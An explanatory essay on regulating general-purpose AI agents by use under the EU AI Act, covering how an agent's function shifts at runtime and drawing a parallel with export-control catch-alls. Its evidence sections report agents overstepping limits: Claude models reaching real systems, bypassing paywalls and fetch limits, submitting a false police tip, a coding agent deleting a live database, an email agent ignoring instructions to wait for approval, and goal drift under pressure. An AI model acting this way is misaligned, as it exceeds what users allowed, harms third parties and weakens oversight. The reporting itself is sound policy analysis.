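# Regulating general-purpose AI agents by use when their function changes at runtime

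## What does it mean to regulate an AI agent by its use?

Use-based regulation of artificial intelligence sets legal duties according to how a system is used, rather than how it is built or what it can do. The best-known law of this kind is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. It imposes almost no duties on spam filters but many on software that sorts job applicants. This approach works most easily when a product has a single, fixed function. General-purpose AI agents have many possible functions, and their tasks can change from week to week after a company has bought them, without anyone releasing a new product.

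### General-purpose agents

A general-purpose agent is an AI system that plans and acts through tools over many steps and is not built for one task. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the traits that distinguish agents from other AI systems. An agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks and orders them. It uses outside software, such as a browser, a database or an email account, which is the main thing that separates it from a language model on its own. It carries out the intermediate steps without a person approving each one, though products differ a good deal in how much approval they require. Its actions have effects outside the system, such as sending an email or making a payment. Finally, it evaluates the results and adjusts its plan.

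Dots, a set of agents inside OpenAI's ChatGPT, are a current example. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for its more expensive subscriptions. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that on 2 December the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month and brought them to Europe. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that each one works from its own computer in the cloud and can reach more than 4,000 apps.

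Dots also work when the user has set no task, by searching the connected apps for something useful to do. One early tester had forgotten to bill a publication; his agent found the omission, prepared the invoice and held it for his approval. OpenAI makes the connections read-only during these searches, so the agent cannot send messages or change anything. At other times, an automatic check runs before any action that could affect the user's accounts or share information.

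OpenAI promotes Dots for their breadth. *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of its launch announcement, presents them as agents designed to handle anything. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* include catching a rise in an internet bill, rearranging volunteers' shifts and building a website for a small business. According to the same announcement, Dots are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, a plan for organisations. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, writes that this default starts later, after a free trial that ends on 13 January. On either account, an employer's staff could have such an agent before anyone has decided what it is for.

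OpenAI has also previewed a narrower product. Riley describes specialist agents that an employer sets up with their own credentials for a single defined job, such as procurement or invoice processing. An invoice agent's use is easy to state, but a general agent is for whatever task comes up, and a law that depends on use has to account for that.

### Rules that follow the use

Regulating by use means that the rules for a thing depend on what it is used for. The idea is older than AI. A van needs one set of papers to carry furniture and another to carry paying passengers, even though the van itself is the same. The AI Act applies this idea to software. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes the Act as setting rules for "specific uses of AI" and sorts those uses into four risk tiers, each with a given set of duties.

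The top tier consists of nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The next tier covers high-risk uses, which the Act permits under strict conditions. The third covers uses that mainly require openness: people should know when they are talking to a machine, and certain AI-generated content needs a label. The Act introduces no rules for the last tier, minimal or no risk, which covers all other uses. Most AI systems in the EU fall into this tier. *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states the principle that the higher the risk of an application, the stricter the regulation.

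Most of the law's requirements apply to high-risk systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that a system can qualify as high-risk either because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain existing EU safety laws, or because its intended use falls in one of eight areas listed in an annex to the Act, including education, employment and the administration of justice. Before such a system goes on the market, it must have a risk assessment, good data, activity logs, detailed documentation and arrangements for human oversight. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for products.

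The AI Act has no separate tier for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* takes the view that the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose model already cover agents, but calls the Commission's thinking on them "only preliminary". The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the trained networks on which agents run, and the strictest of these rules depend on a model's capability and reach. But whether the high-risk duties for hiring apply to an agent depends on how it is used.

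Those duties fall on different parties. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the provider as the party that develops a system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the party that uses the system under its own authority. The definition excludes private use, so someone whose Dot looks for a flat is not a deployer. A firm whose staff use Dots at work is a deployer, with OpenAI as the provider. The provider's description of the product counts first, because the Act ties the high-risk tier to "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation.

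This division of labour has a weakness, because the provider defines the agent's purpose but the deployer finds out what it actually does. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the companies that build the underlying models generally have the most technical expertise, while system providers and deployers are better placed to understand the setting in which an agent works. With a general office product, much of the knowledge about that setting will be the deployer's alone.

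### Why legislators chose use

The main argument for regulating by use is that the same model can be harmless in one setting and determine whether someone gets a job in another. This is already true of products on sale. *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers* (2025), in The Guardian, reported that an earlier agent, released by OpenAI in July 2025, could find restaurant reservations, go shopping and draw up lists of candidates for job vacancies. A mistake in a list of candidates is more serious than one in a restaurant booking because it can deprive someone of a livelihood, and that person may never learn that software was involved.

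Nannini and colleagues observe that the vast majority of agents share the same basic design, a language model that calls on tools. They argue that an agent's legal position depends on the domain in which it operates, the kind of outside actions it performs and the people whose rights those actions affect. Two agents running on the same model can therefore have different duties. In their survey of common agents, one that writes and tests code must meet transparency rules and, in some cases, cybersecurity law, while one that screens CVs and ranks candidates must meet the full set of high-risk duties.

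*Recital 57* of the Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies the rules for AI in employment by citing the effect of such systems on people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights as workers. The European Commission's *Employment* adds that AI in recruitment may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. Rejected applicants also have difficulty showing unfair treatment because it is hard to find out why a system produced a particular result. These harms do not arise when the same model summarises a sales report, so a law that applied the hiring rules to such summaries would burden many people without protecting anyone.

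Use is also a more lasting basis for law than technology, because uses such as hiring will remain after today's agents are obsolete. According to Nannini and colleagues, the legislators chose a functional, technology-neutral definition of an AI system so that they would not have to rewrite it whenever designs changed.

These are good arguments, and agents do little to weaken them, because what happens to an applicant still depends on what a person or a system does with the application. But regulating by use requires someone to know the use when the duties attach. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes systems with clear boundaries at deployment, fairly stable risks and well-defined roles for the people involved, and that these assumptions become "brittle" when a system can act and adapt by itself. Export control law, which has long covered goods with both civil and military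 uses, faces a similar uncertainty about purpose.

### How an agent's use can change

A runtime shift is any change in a deployed agent's use that occurs without a new product release. It can happen through *reassignment*, *extension* or *drift*.

In reassignment, a person gives the agent a new kind of task. For example, someone who has been using it to tidy spreadsheets asks it to negotiate with a supplier.

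Extension occurs when someone gives an agent tools, data or permissions that make new uses possible. The agent's behavior may not visibly change. For example, an agent given access to the company's bank account may keep tidying spreadsheets for months, even though it can now make payments.

Drift occurs when an agent moves into an activity that nobody assigned. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in an office. Much of what went wrong was bad shopkeeping, such as selling metal cubes below cost. This was not drift, because Claude was still doing its assigned activity, though poorly. But Claude also proposed to deliver products in person, and when someone pointed out that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team. That was drift, because raising a security alarm was not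 part of running a vending machine.

An agent's use can drift without a malfunction. The tester's invoice was useful and, as far as anyone reported, correct, but no one had requested it. A user who leaves such searches switched on has agreed to something, but hardly to each activity that may result. Drift in this sense is also narrower than what Nannini and colleagues call "runtime behavioral drift", which concerns changes in how a deployed system behaves, since an agent's behaviour can change a good deal while its use stays the same.

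Function creep is the gradual spread of a system, across an organisation or a state, to purposes for which nobody approved it. It usually takes months or years and doesn't require advanced technology, whereas a runtime shift happens to one deployed agent and may take less than a minute. For example, a firm might install door badges to account for everyone in a fire, and managers might later use the records to see who comes in late, even though the badge system itself hasn't changed. An agent deployed for other work that ranks job candidates once has undergone a runtime shift, but not function creep. The shift leads to function creep if managers like the result and other departments adopt the practice.

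### The office agent

Suppose a company licenses a general office agent for all its staff. The supplier sells it for everyday work rather than for a particular department. Under the Act, the supplier is the provider and the company is the deployer. The agent's use then changes in stages.

| Step | What happens | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff use the agent to summarise documents. | None: this is the starting use |
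| 2 | An administrator gives it access to the HR mailbox. | Extension |
| 3 | An HR officer tells it to "deal with the applications". | Reassignment |
| 4 | The agent ranks the candidates, which nobody asked it to do. | Drift |

The activity at step 4 is clearly one the legislators meant to cover. The Act's list of high-risk uses, which Statewatch reprints in *Annex I*, includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", and the European Commission gives an automated ranking tool as an example. Having a human make the final choice would not necessarily help the company, since the Commission counts a system in another example as high-risk because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. A read-only restriction like the one OpenAI places on unprompted searches would not prevent the ranking either, because an agent can rank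 candidates just by reading their applications and producing a list.

Step 3 is less clear because "deal with" might mean sending acknowledgements, filing the letters by date, discarding the incomplete ones or drawing up a shortlist. The HR officer may say that she only wanted the letters answered. The supplier may reply that ranking is a normal way to deal with a pile of applications. If that is right, step 4 was part of the assignment and there was no drift. The line between reassignment and drift can therefore depend on how one reads a hurried four-word instruction.

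There is a case for starting the high-risk duties at each of the four steps, but each choice has a drawback. If they begin at step 1, because the agent could one day rank candidates, the supplier must meet the standards for hiring software even for customers who only want summaries. Step 2 is a definite event that leaves a record, but the administrator may have connected the mailbox to find a lost meeting invitation. Step 3 makes the duties depend on a vague instruction. Starting at step 4 spares harmless uses, but by then the ranking exists, and the law requires the risk assessment, documentation and data checks before the product goes on sale. It is also unclear who should bear the duties, since the supplier may never have known about the mailbox, and the company did not build the agent and may be unable to say how it produced the ranking.

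## How much do agents' tasks change after deployment?

The office agent in the example went from summarising documents to ranking job candidates without anyone buying a new product. The evidence on how often this happens in real companies is uneven. Researchers have run experiments on drift, and AI companies have published reports about agents that did things nobody wanted. Hardly any of the evidence is directly about reassignment and extension, although these are probably more common, since someone only has to make a new request or connect an account.

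Most of the people who gathered this evidence wanted to know whether agents do their jobs well and stay under control. Applying a law based on use requires knowing whether an agent has taken up a different activity. The use of a document-summarising agent does not change when its summaries are poor, but it does change if the agent starts ranking applicants. That change may bring its owner under the high-risk rules, even if the rankings are good.

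### Reassignment

General-purpose agents are meant to switch between tasks. Someone who asks a Dot to build a website on Monday and to query an internet bill on Tuesday is using the product normally, and the change does not affect the risk tier, because neither activity is on the high-risk list. How often a new request falls on that list therefore matters more than how many different things people ask their agents to do.

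A small change in an agent's task can make it high-risk. In the survey of common agents by Nannini and colleagues, a customer service agent looks up a customer's order history and processes a refund, which brings in transparency and data protection rules but not the high-risk duties. If the company builds the same agent into its decisions on credit or insurance, the agent becomes high-risk. An accounting agent that takes figures from invoices, checks them against purchase orders and triggers the payments also stays outside the high-risk tier until someone has it assess creditworthiness. A manager who already uses the agent to chase late payers could easily ask it which private customers deserve credit next time. The survey covers which legal categories these uses fall into, but it has no data on how many agents move from one category to another.

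A company cannot rely on the agent to refuse, either. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on conversations in which a user's requests gradually became riskier, and found that the models produced the unsafe result in 44.4% of cases overall.

### Extension

The tools and permissions around a model determine much of what it can be used for. Bisconti and colleagues point out that the same model can pose different risks in different software. A model without permission to write files cannot damage them, and one with a browser may open unvetted web pages. It would therefore make sense to count permissions. However, the best-documented extensions of permissions were accidental and happened in security tests rather than in office use.

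Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of other organisations. All four occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet, which extended its reach without anyone deciding to do so.

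These cases were also hard to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run, and found three of the four cases. The search missed a set of transcripts, and the company did not discover the fourth case, which dated from January, until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four cases and no others of similar or worse severity.

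The four cases Anthropic found in 481 million transcripts don't show how often agents' tasks change in ordinary companies. The transcripts came from tests, training and the logs of helper agents, and Anthropic was looking for serious incidents. Such a search would not catch an administrator connecting an HR mailbox to an office agent.

The agents' use also did not change in the four cases. According to Anthropic, the models never switched from their assigned exercises to another task, and in some cases they tried to stop. The accidental connection made the task far more consequential because the target was now a real organisation, but it did not change the task.

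Something similar happened when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately switched on internet access for a test that asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

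Nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, is a high rate. But in this case, as in the other four, the model ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that accompany Anthropic's generally released models, and the exercise called for breaking into something. Anthropic considers the behaviour in the four earlier cases unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out an attack.

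### Unintended actions on real websites

In October, a month after the assessment of the four break-ins, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts further cases into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, and judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

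One case became public in more detail because it involved the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks for randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site that collects tips, and filled in a form saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. The department did not know about it until Anthropic got in touch 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). In a separate incident, a model submitted forms on another government website instead of stopping just before submission.

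The other tasks were just as mundane. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), lists web search, scientific analysis, form-filling and data collection, none of which involves attacking computers. It adds that Anthropic thinks instructions that clearly stated the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network might have prevented some of the failures. But the company acknowledges that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. The HR officer's "deal with the applications" is an example.

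Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reports that the company is changing its training to make this less likely, and that it notified each agency involved and briefed the White House. Anthropic also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has checked its security and monitoring. This protects other people's websites from Anthropic's tests, but switching off access is not much of a remedy for a company that bought an agent to work on the web.

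An agent that gets round a paywall to collect data is still being used to collect data, though by improper means, and the same is true of the trick with shortened URLs. Running commands on someone else's server is harder to describe as web search or scientific analysis. It is arguably drift if use is defined by activity, but not if it is defined by purpose, since the agent was presumably still trying to finish its assignment.

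It is harder to say whether the police tip was a change of task. Nobody told Claude to report on a murder, but Anthropic had let the model choose its task, so the tip could count as part of the assignment. Either way, the tip was alarming but would not have been a high-risk use under the AI Act. The Act's entries on law enforcement cover systems that the police use, or that others use on their behalf, and Claude was writing to the police as a member of the public might.

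### Experiments on goal drift

Experiments that run agents for long periods can measure change more closely than incident reports can. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, which they define as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They had language models manage a simulated share portfolio at a fictional firm, Apex Capital. The agent's standing instructions gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. At each time step, representing one quarter of a year, the agent received new prices and could trade shares.

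The researchers then tried to divert the agent from its goal. In one setting, they gave the agent news articles and stakeholder emails that argued for a competing goal, such as profit, but never directly ordered it to switch. In another, they instructed the agent to pursue profit for a time, as a step towards cutting emissions, and then return to its original goal. A further setting combined the two.

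The main score compares each test with an undisturbed baseline run. If *b* is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in suitable stocks in the baseline, and *e* is the share in the test, the drift score is *b* − *e*, or zero if the agent does better in the test. For example, an agent that invests 80% of its budget suitably in the baseline and 60% under pressure scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A second score measures inaction, meaning a failure to sell the unsuitable stocks left over from the temporary goal. The team averaged the results of each evaluation over 20 random seeds.

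All four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) drifted to some degree. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Adding a few sentences saying that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced the scores significantly in every case.

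When the agent had to switch goals, the emphatic wording did not stop GPT-4o mini from drifting substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still returned to its original goal after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and in 240 runs it never bought the wrong stocks often enough to score above zero. Yet the same model had scored above 0.9 under pressure when its instructions merely stated that it should maximise profit. How far an agent drifts seems to depend a good deal on the wording of its instructions, as well as on the model.

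None of this is a change of use in the legal sense. A portfolio manager that buys clean companies when its client wanted profitable ones is still managing a portfolio. The client may have reason to complain, but the agent's risk tier does not change. The experiment could not have detected a change of use, because the simulation let the agent only trade shares. Even the maximum drift score of 1 would mean that the agent was still doing its assigned activity, but as wrongly as possible.

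Experiments by Arike and colleagues suggest that agents drift from their goals because they copy the pattern of their own recent behaviour. The researchers first suspected that agents lose their goal as the original instructions get further back in the context. But when they replaced the agent's earlier work with meaningless filler of the same length, drift was mostly much lower, which counts against that explanation. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose as the strings accumulated. Most of the correlations behind the copying explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

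If the explanation is right, the longer an agent runs, the less likely it is to change what it does. It would be less likely to take up new activities on its own, but it might also continue a temporary assignment after it was supposed to end. A company might lend its office agent to HR for a week of recruitment and find that it goes on sorting applicants afterwards. The models in the experiment were worse at abandoning old holdings than at choosing new ones, which is consistent with this explanation. But a trading simulation is very different from HR work, so the result may not carry over.

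The models date from 2024. The researchers advise against using their test to compare newer models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low scores in the switching tests showed that the test was already too easy. They also doubt that real agents would face such starkly opposed goals or such persistent pressure. A follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), also concludes that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals, but it again studies changes in goals rather than uses.

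### Project Vend

In Anthropic's Project Vend trials, Claude ran vending machines in offices with real customers. It was instructed to stock things that employees would want, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. Gardhouse and colleagues report that Claude began well, finding suppliers for the speciality drinks people requested, but had lost money by the end of the month. It gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them and did not notice that they were exploiting its pricing.

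Some months later, Anthropic repeated the trial with improved models, better oversight tools and a second AI agent as "CEO". The shop did much better in the company's own offices. The same system then ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish for the machine.

The call to security in the first trial was a brief case of drift, but the other incidents were failures of performance. Giving away a games console is bad shopkeeping and live fish are unusual stock, but in both cases the agent was still running a shop. Gardhouse and colleagues are right to treat the trials as evidence that agents fail unpredictably and that users can easily manipulate them. The trials are much weaker evidence that agents left alone will take up new occupations.

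The same system produced different results in the two offices, where the people around it were different. This matters for regulation by use because a provider that tests an agent on its own premises may learn little about what the agent will do for a deployer whose staff treat it differently.

### Overreach and change of use

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, is the nearest thing to a general record of agents exceeding their instructions. It contains 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Twenty-five involve both.

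The forty-four incidents can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many runs were uneventful or how many incidents went unnoticed or unpublished. Overreach also differs from a change of use. Bisconti and colleagues describe several well-known failures of this general kind. The software company Replit's coding agent reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, affecting the records of more than 1,200 executives and companies. Another agent, OpenClaw, began deleting a security researcher's inbox despite instructions to wait for her approval. Both agents did serious damage or started to, but Replit's was still working on software and OpenClaw was still handling email.

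An agent's use can also change without any overreach. Suppose the office agent ranks the candidates and the HR officer is delighted, because she had vaguely hoped for a ranking. The case would not belong in METR's catalogue, because the agent has not acted against her intention or hidden anything. It would not count as goal drift either, since the agent pursued the goal it was given. Yet this case matters most for the AI Act, whether or not the change of use also counts as a substantial modification of the system.

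Nobody has measured how often ordinary deployments cross into a listed use in this way. To find out, researchers would need a sample of companies using general agents for everyday work and a record of each agent's original purpose. They would have to track the tasks and permissions that people added over some months, and someone who knows the Act's list would have to judge which of the resulting activities fall on it. They would also have to separate the changes a person requested from those the agent made by itself, which is partly a matter of interpretation, as the vague instruction to HR's agent shows.

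Without such a study, the frequency of the problem can only be guessed. Most changes of use probably come from people rather than from drift, because an agent that accepts almost any task can be given a new one directly. If so, a rule aimed mainly at drift would miss most of the cases in which an agent does what someone asked.

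## How do export controls handle goods that can be used for almost anything?

Export controls are laws that require a licence before certain goods, software or know-how leave a country. They have long applied to products whose makers cannot tell how a buyer will use them. For example, inspecting a pump doesn't show whether the buyer will use it to move milk or the ingredients of a nerve agent.

Governments control exports in two layers. A control list names items that need a licence because of their technical features. A catch-all control requires a licence for an unlisted item when its recipient or its end use (what the recipient will do with it) falls into a named dangerous category. Export law therefore regulates items by capability when it can describe the dangerous ones, and otherwise by use.

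### Control lists

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) governs exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Exporters compare a product's specifications with the control list in Annex I, and the buyer's plans are irrelevant at this stage. A listed machine tool needs an authorisation, the EU's term for a licence, even if the customer makes bicycle parts, though a general authorisation may already cover sales to certain countries. The American equivalent of Annex I is the Commerce Control List.

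A list of controlled goods is easy to apply because the exporter only has to know its own product. But most trade is in unlisted goods. Brian Nilsson, then a US Commerce Department official, put their share of American exports at over 95% in a speech (Nilsson 2000, *"Catch All" Controls*). A list long enough to include everything useful to a weapons programme would cover much of ordinary industry.

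Buyers can also use the control list to work out how to avoid it. Rietz (2002), the author of *Germany's Export Control Law in the New Millennium*, is a lawyer who defended German executives over illegal exports, especially to Iraq. He describes suspect countries ordering a product slightly different from the listed one and converting it, at great expense, after delivery. Others split an order into consignments too small to reach the list's limits.

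### Iraq and the first catch-alls

The United States introduced a catch-all for nuclear end uses in the early 1980s and added others in response to Iraq's weapons programmes. The Wisconsin Project, an American research group on nuclear arms control, examined 771 licences that the Commerce Department had approved for exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990. The licences covered $1.5 billion of dual-use goods, from advanced computers to precision machine tools. Some buyers were organisations that US intelligence officials knew were working on nuclear weapons and missiles.

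A catch-all would not have stopped those sales, because the exporters had applied for licences and received them. The officials who approved them were at fault. But Iraq had also used simpler dual-use goods to make missiles and chemical and biological weapons, according to Nilsson, and a catch-all could cover those goods. The United States was also removing many items from its controls as the Cold War ended, and the number of individual licences it processed fell from 175,000 in 1980 to fewer than 13,000 in 1999. Nilsson presents the catch-all as a way to balance freer trade against the need to limit the spread of weapons.

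The White House (1990) announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative on 13 December 1990. The initiative put worldwide controls on 50 chemicals, required licences for exports that might contribute to missiles or to chemical and biological weapons, and set penalties for Americans who knowingly helped such programmes. When the regulations came out the following March, the White House (1991) linked them to Saddam Hussein's use of chemical weapons and Scud missiles. The controls on Americans' activities applied to those who "know or are informed" that their efforts would assist a foreign weapons programme.

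Germany tightened its law in 1990 and again in 1992, after inspectors and others uncovered extensive illegal deliveries by German companies to Iraq and Libya. It adopted its own catch-all clause, but a senior official warned that without shared information about suspect buyers the clause "could become an empty box" (Wisconsin Project's *The U.S. Could Learn from Germany's New Export Controls*). The European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 3381/94* (1994) then created a catch-all for all member states. It distinguished, as the EU still does, between exporters whom the authorities had informed of a dangerous use, those who were aware of one, and those who had grounds for suspecting one.

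### What triggers the duty

Article 4 of the current EU regulation names only a few end uses. The main one is any use connected with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or with missiles that can deliver them. This includes making, storing, maintaining and detecting such weapons. The article also covers military end uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for military goods exported illegally from the EU.

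An exporter's duties for an unlisted item then depend on what it has learned and from whom. The table compares Article 4 with the corresponding American rules on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological end uses.

| What the exporter has | EU, Article 4 | US, sections 744.2 to 744.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A notice from the authority | Needs an authorisation | Needs a licence |
| Knowledge of the dangerous use | Must notify the authority, which decides whether to require an authorisation | Needs a licence |
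| Grounds for suspicion | Needs an authorisation if national law requires one | Must resolve the suspicion before exporting |

EU and US rules differ mainly when an exporter discovers the dangerous use for itself. In the EU, the exporter must report what it knows, and the authority decides whether the export needs a licence. In the United States, the exporter needs a licence once it knows of the use, and it can legally count as knowing without being certain.

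Article 5 of the EU regulation is a separate catch-all for cyber-surveillance items, with similar triggers. It applies when an item may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, but it covers only items "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people through their data and communications. An ordinary office agent would fall outside Article 5 even if a police ministry used it to sort dissidents' emails. However, Article 9 lets individual member states control other unlisted items on human rights grounds. Governments have made only limited use of the cyber-surveillance catch-all, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

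The American triggers are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on dual-use exports, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. Part 744 contains many more triggers than the three in the table. Section 744.21 covers military end uses in several countries. For China it applies only to a specified set of items, while for Russia and Belarus it applies to everything subject to the regulations. Section 744.22 covers military-intelligence end uses in China, Russia and some other countries, and section 744.23 covers certain supercomputers and chip factories. The China rule in section 744.21 combines the two layers by controlling described products only for a described use.

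### Notices, statements and conditions

An authority uses an is-informed notice to tell an exporter that it needs a licence, so the exporter cannot claim that it did not know. Nilsson traces the American version to requests from industry. When the catch-all rules came in, exporters told the government that they did not know which buyers and uses it was worried about, so officials began to inform them by letter or by publishing a buyer's name. If a notice arrives when the goods are already on their way, the exporter may not continue with the transaction until it has a licence.

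These letters are usually private and narrow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has used them fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A typical letter requires the recipient to get a licence before dealing with specific buyers and often precedes a public rule.

Article 12 of the EU regulation requires an exporter applying for a licence to provide complete information about the end user, the country of destination and the end use. An individual authorisation also requires an end-use statement, normally signed by the buyer, unless the authority grants an exemption. The buyer knows how it plans to use the item, although it may lie. The AI Act instead takes the intended purpose from the provider's own documents.

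The authority can attach conditions to a licence. In the same announcement that launched the 1990 initiative, the White House approved several long-delayed exports of general-purpose, high-performance computers to Brazil, India and China, with safeguards to ensure that the buyers used them only for peaceful civilian purposes. EU authorities can also suspend, modify or revoke an authorisation. Customs officers can hold a shipment at the border if they suspect that circumstances have materially changed since the authorisation was granted.

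### One pump, two buyers

Suppose a German company makes a corrosion-resistant pump whose performance falls just short of every entry in Annex I. A dairy in a country without an arms embargo orders four. The company checks the list, has no reason to suspect a link with weapons, and ships the pumps without an authorisation.

A trading firm in the same country then orders four identical pumps. During a phone call about spare seals, the firm's engineer accidentally reveals that the pumps are for a plant making a nerve agent. The German company is now aware of a use listed in Article 4, so it must notify the authority before going further. The authority can require an authorisation and refuse to grant it.

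Few buyers are so careless. If the engineer says nothing, the company may not know that anything is wrong, but an intelligence service may know whom the trading firm is buying for. The authority can then inform the company that the pumps may be intended for chemical weapons. Once it does, the sale needs an authorisation, even though the pumps themselves are no different.

The catch-all is much weaker if the use changes after export. Suppose the dairy keeps its pumps for two years and then sells them to the nerve agent plant. The German company has not broken Article 4, because that article concerns what the company knew, or what the authority had told it, when it exported the pumps.

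### Chips and the training of models

American rules go further because they also apply after the goods arrive. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that an "in-country transfer" means a change in end use or end user. If the dairy's pumps were subject to these rules, selling them to the weapons plant would be an in-country transfer, and so would keeping them and using them to make the nerve agent. This rule is export law's closest parallel to an AI agent changing function at runtime.

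The policy statement, dated 13 May 2025, applies the catch-all rules to advanced chips used to train AI models for parties based in China, Macau and certain other countries. A supplier may need a licence to ship chips to a data-centre operator if it knows that the operator will use them to train models for such a party. An operator that already has the chips may need one before using them this way. In both cases, the requirement depends on knowledge that the resulting model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

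The law firm WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) points out that the guidance could create licence requirements even though it was not a regulation. Companies that had read it could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk, so they had "knowledge" about exports that would otherwise have needed no licence.

Catch-all controls are harder to apply to AI training than to pumps. The chips help to produce a model rather than going into a weapon, and someone may later use that model for a weapon, for intelligence work or for translation. The use may still be undecided when the chips are shipped, and even when training begins. The guidance deals with this partly by looking at who is behind the training. A customer's headquarters is much easier to identify than its plans for a general-purpose model, but it is a poor predictor of how the customer will use the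 model, since most companies in China are not building weapons.

The statement also covers people. A "US person", which includes American companies and individuals, may need a licence to provide any support for such training. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the US-person controls in section 744.6 do not depend on exporting anything American. If an American used a foreign, openly available model to help develop a biological weapon, the section would prohibit the activity even though no one could control the model. This is the purest form of regulation by use among export controls, because it applies to what a person does with any tool.

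### Models, data and outputs

The control lists are hard to apply to AI models themselves. In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann explains that a model may count as software or as technology, which here means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Software that a list doesn't name is generally controlled only if it was "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item. Technology must be "required" for the item to reach its controlled performance. A basic machine-learning algorithm will usually fail that test because it has many other applications. Training data, such as labelled images of tanks, can reveal more about a model's intended use because the people who select and label it often have a particular goal in mind.

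This reasoning works much less well for a general model that a weapons maker buys off the shelf than for specialised systems. Brockmann acknowledges that such products may end up in sensitive military systems, but argues that controls could not cover all transfers of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. A catch-all control can still apply if the exporter knows of a listed end use. Brockmann also suggests that governments state more clearly which uses of AI should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons.

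Models also produce new information on request, some of which may itself need a licence. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading American developers. For at least one category of weapon or equipment, every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data under the separate US rules for military goods. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get round the models' safeguards. They did not build anything to check the answers, so the tests do not show how useful the information would be.

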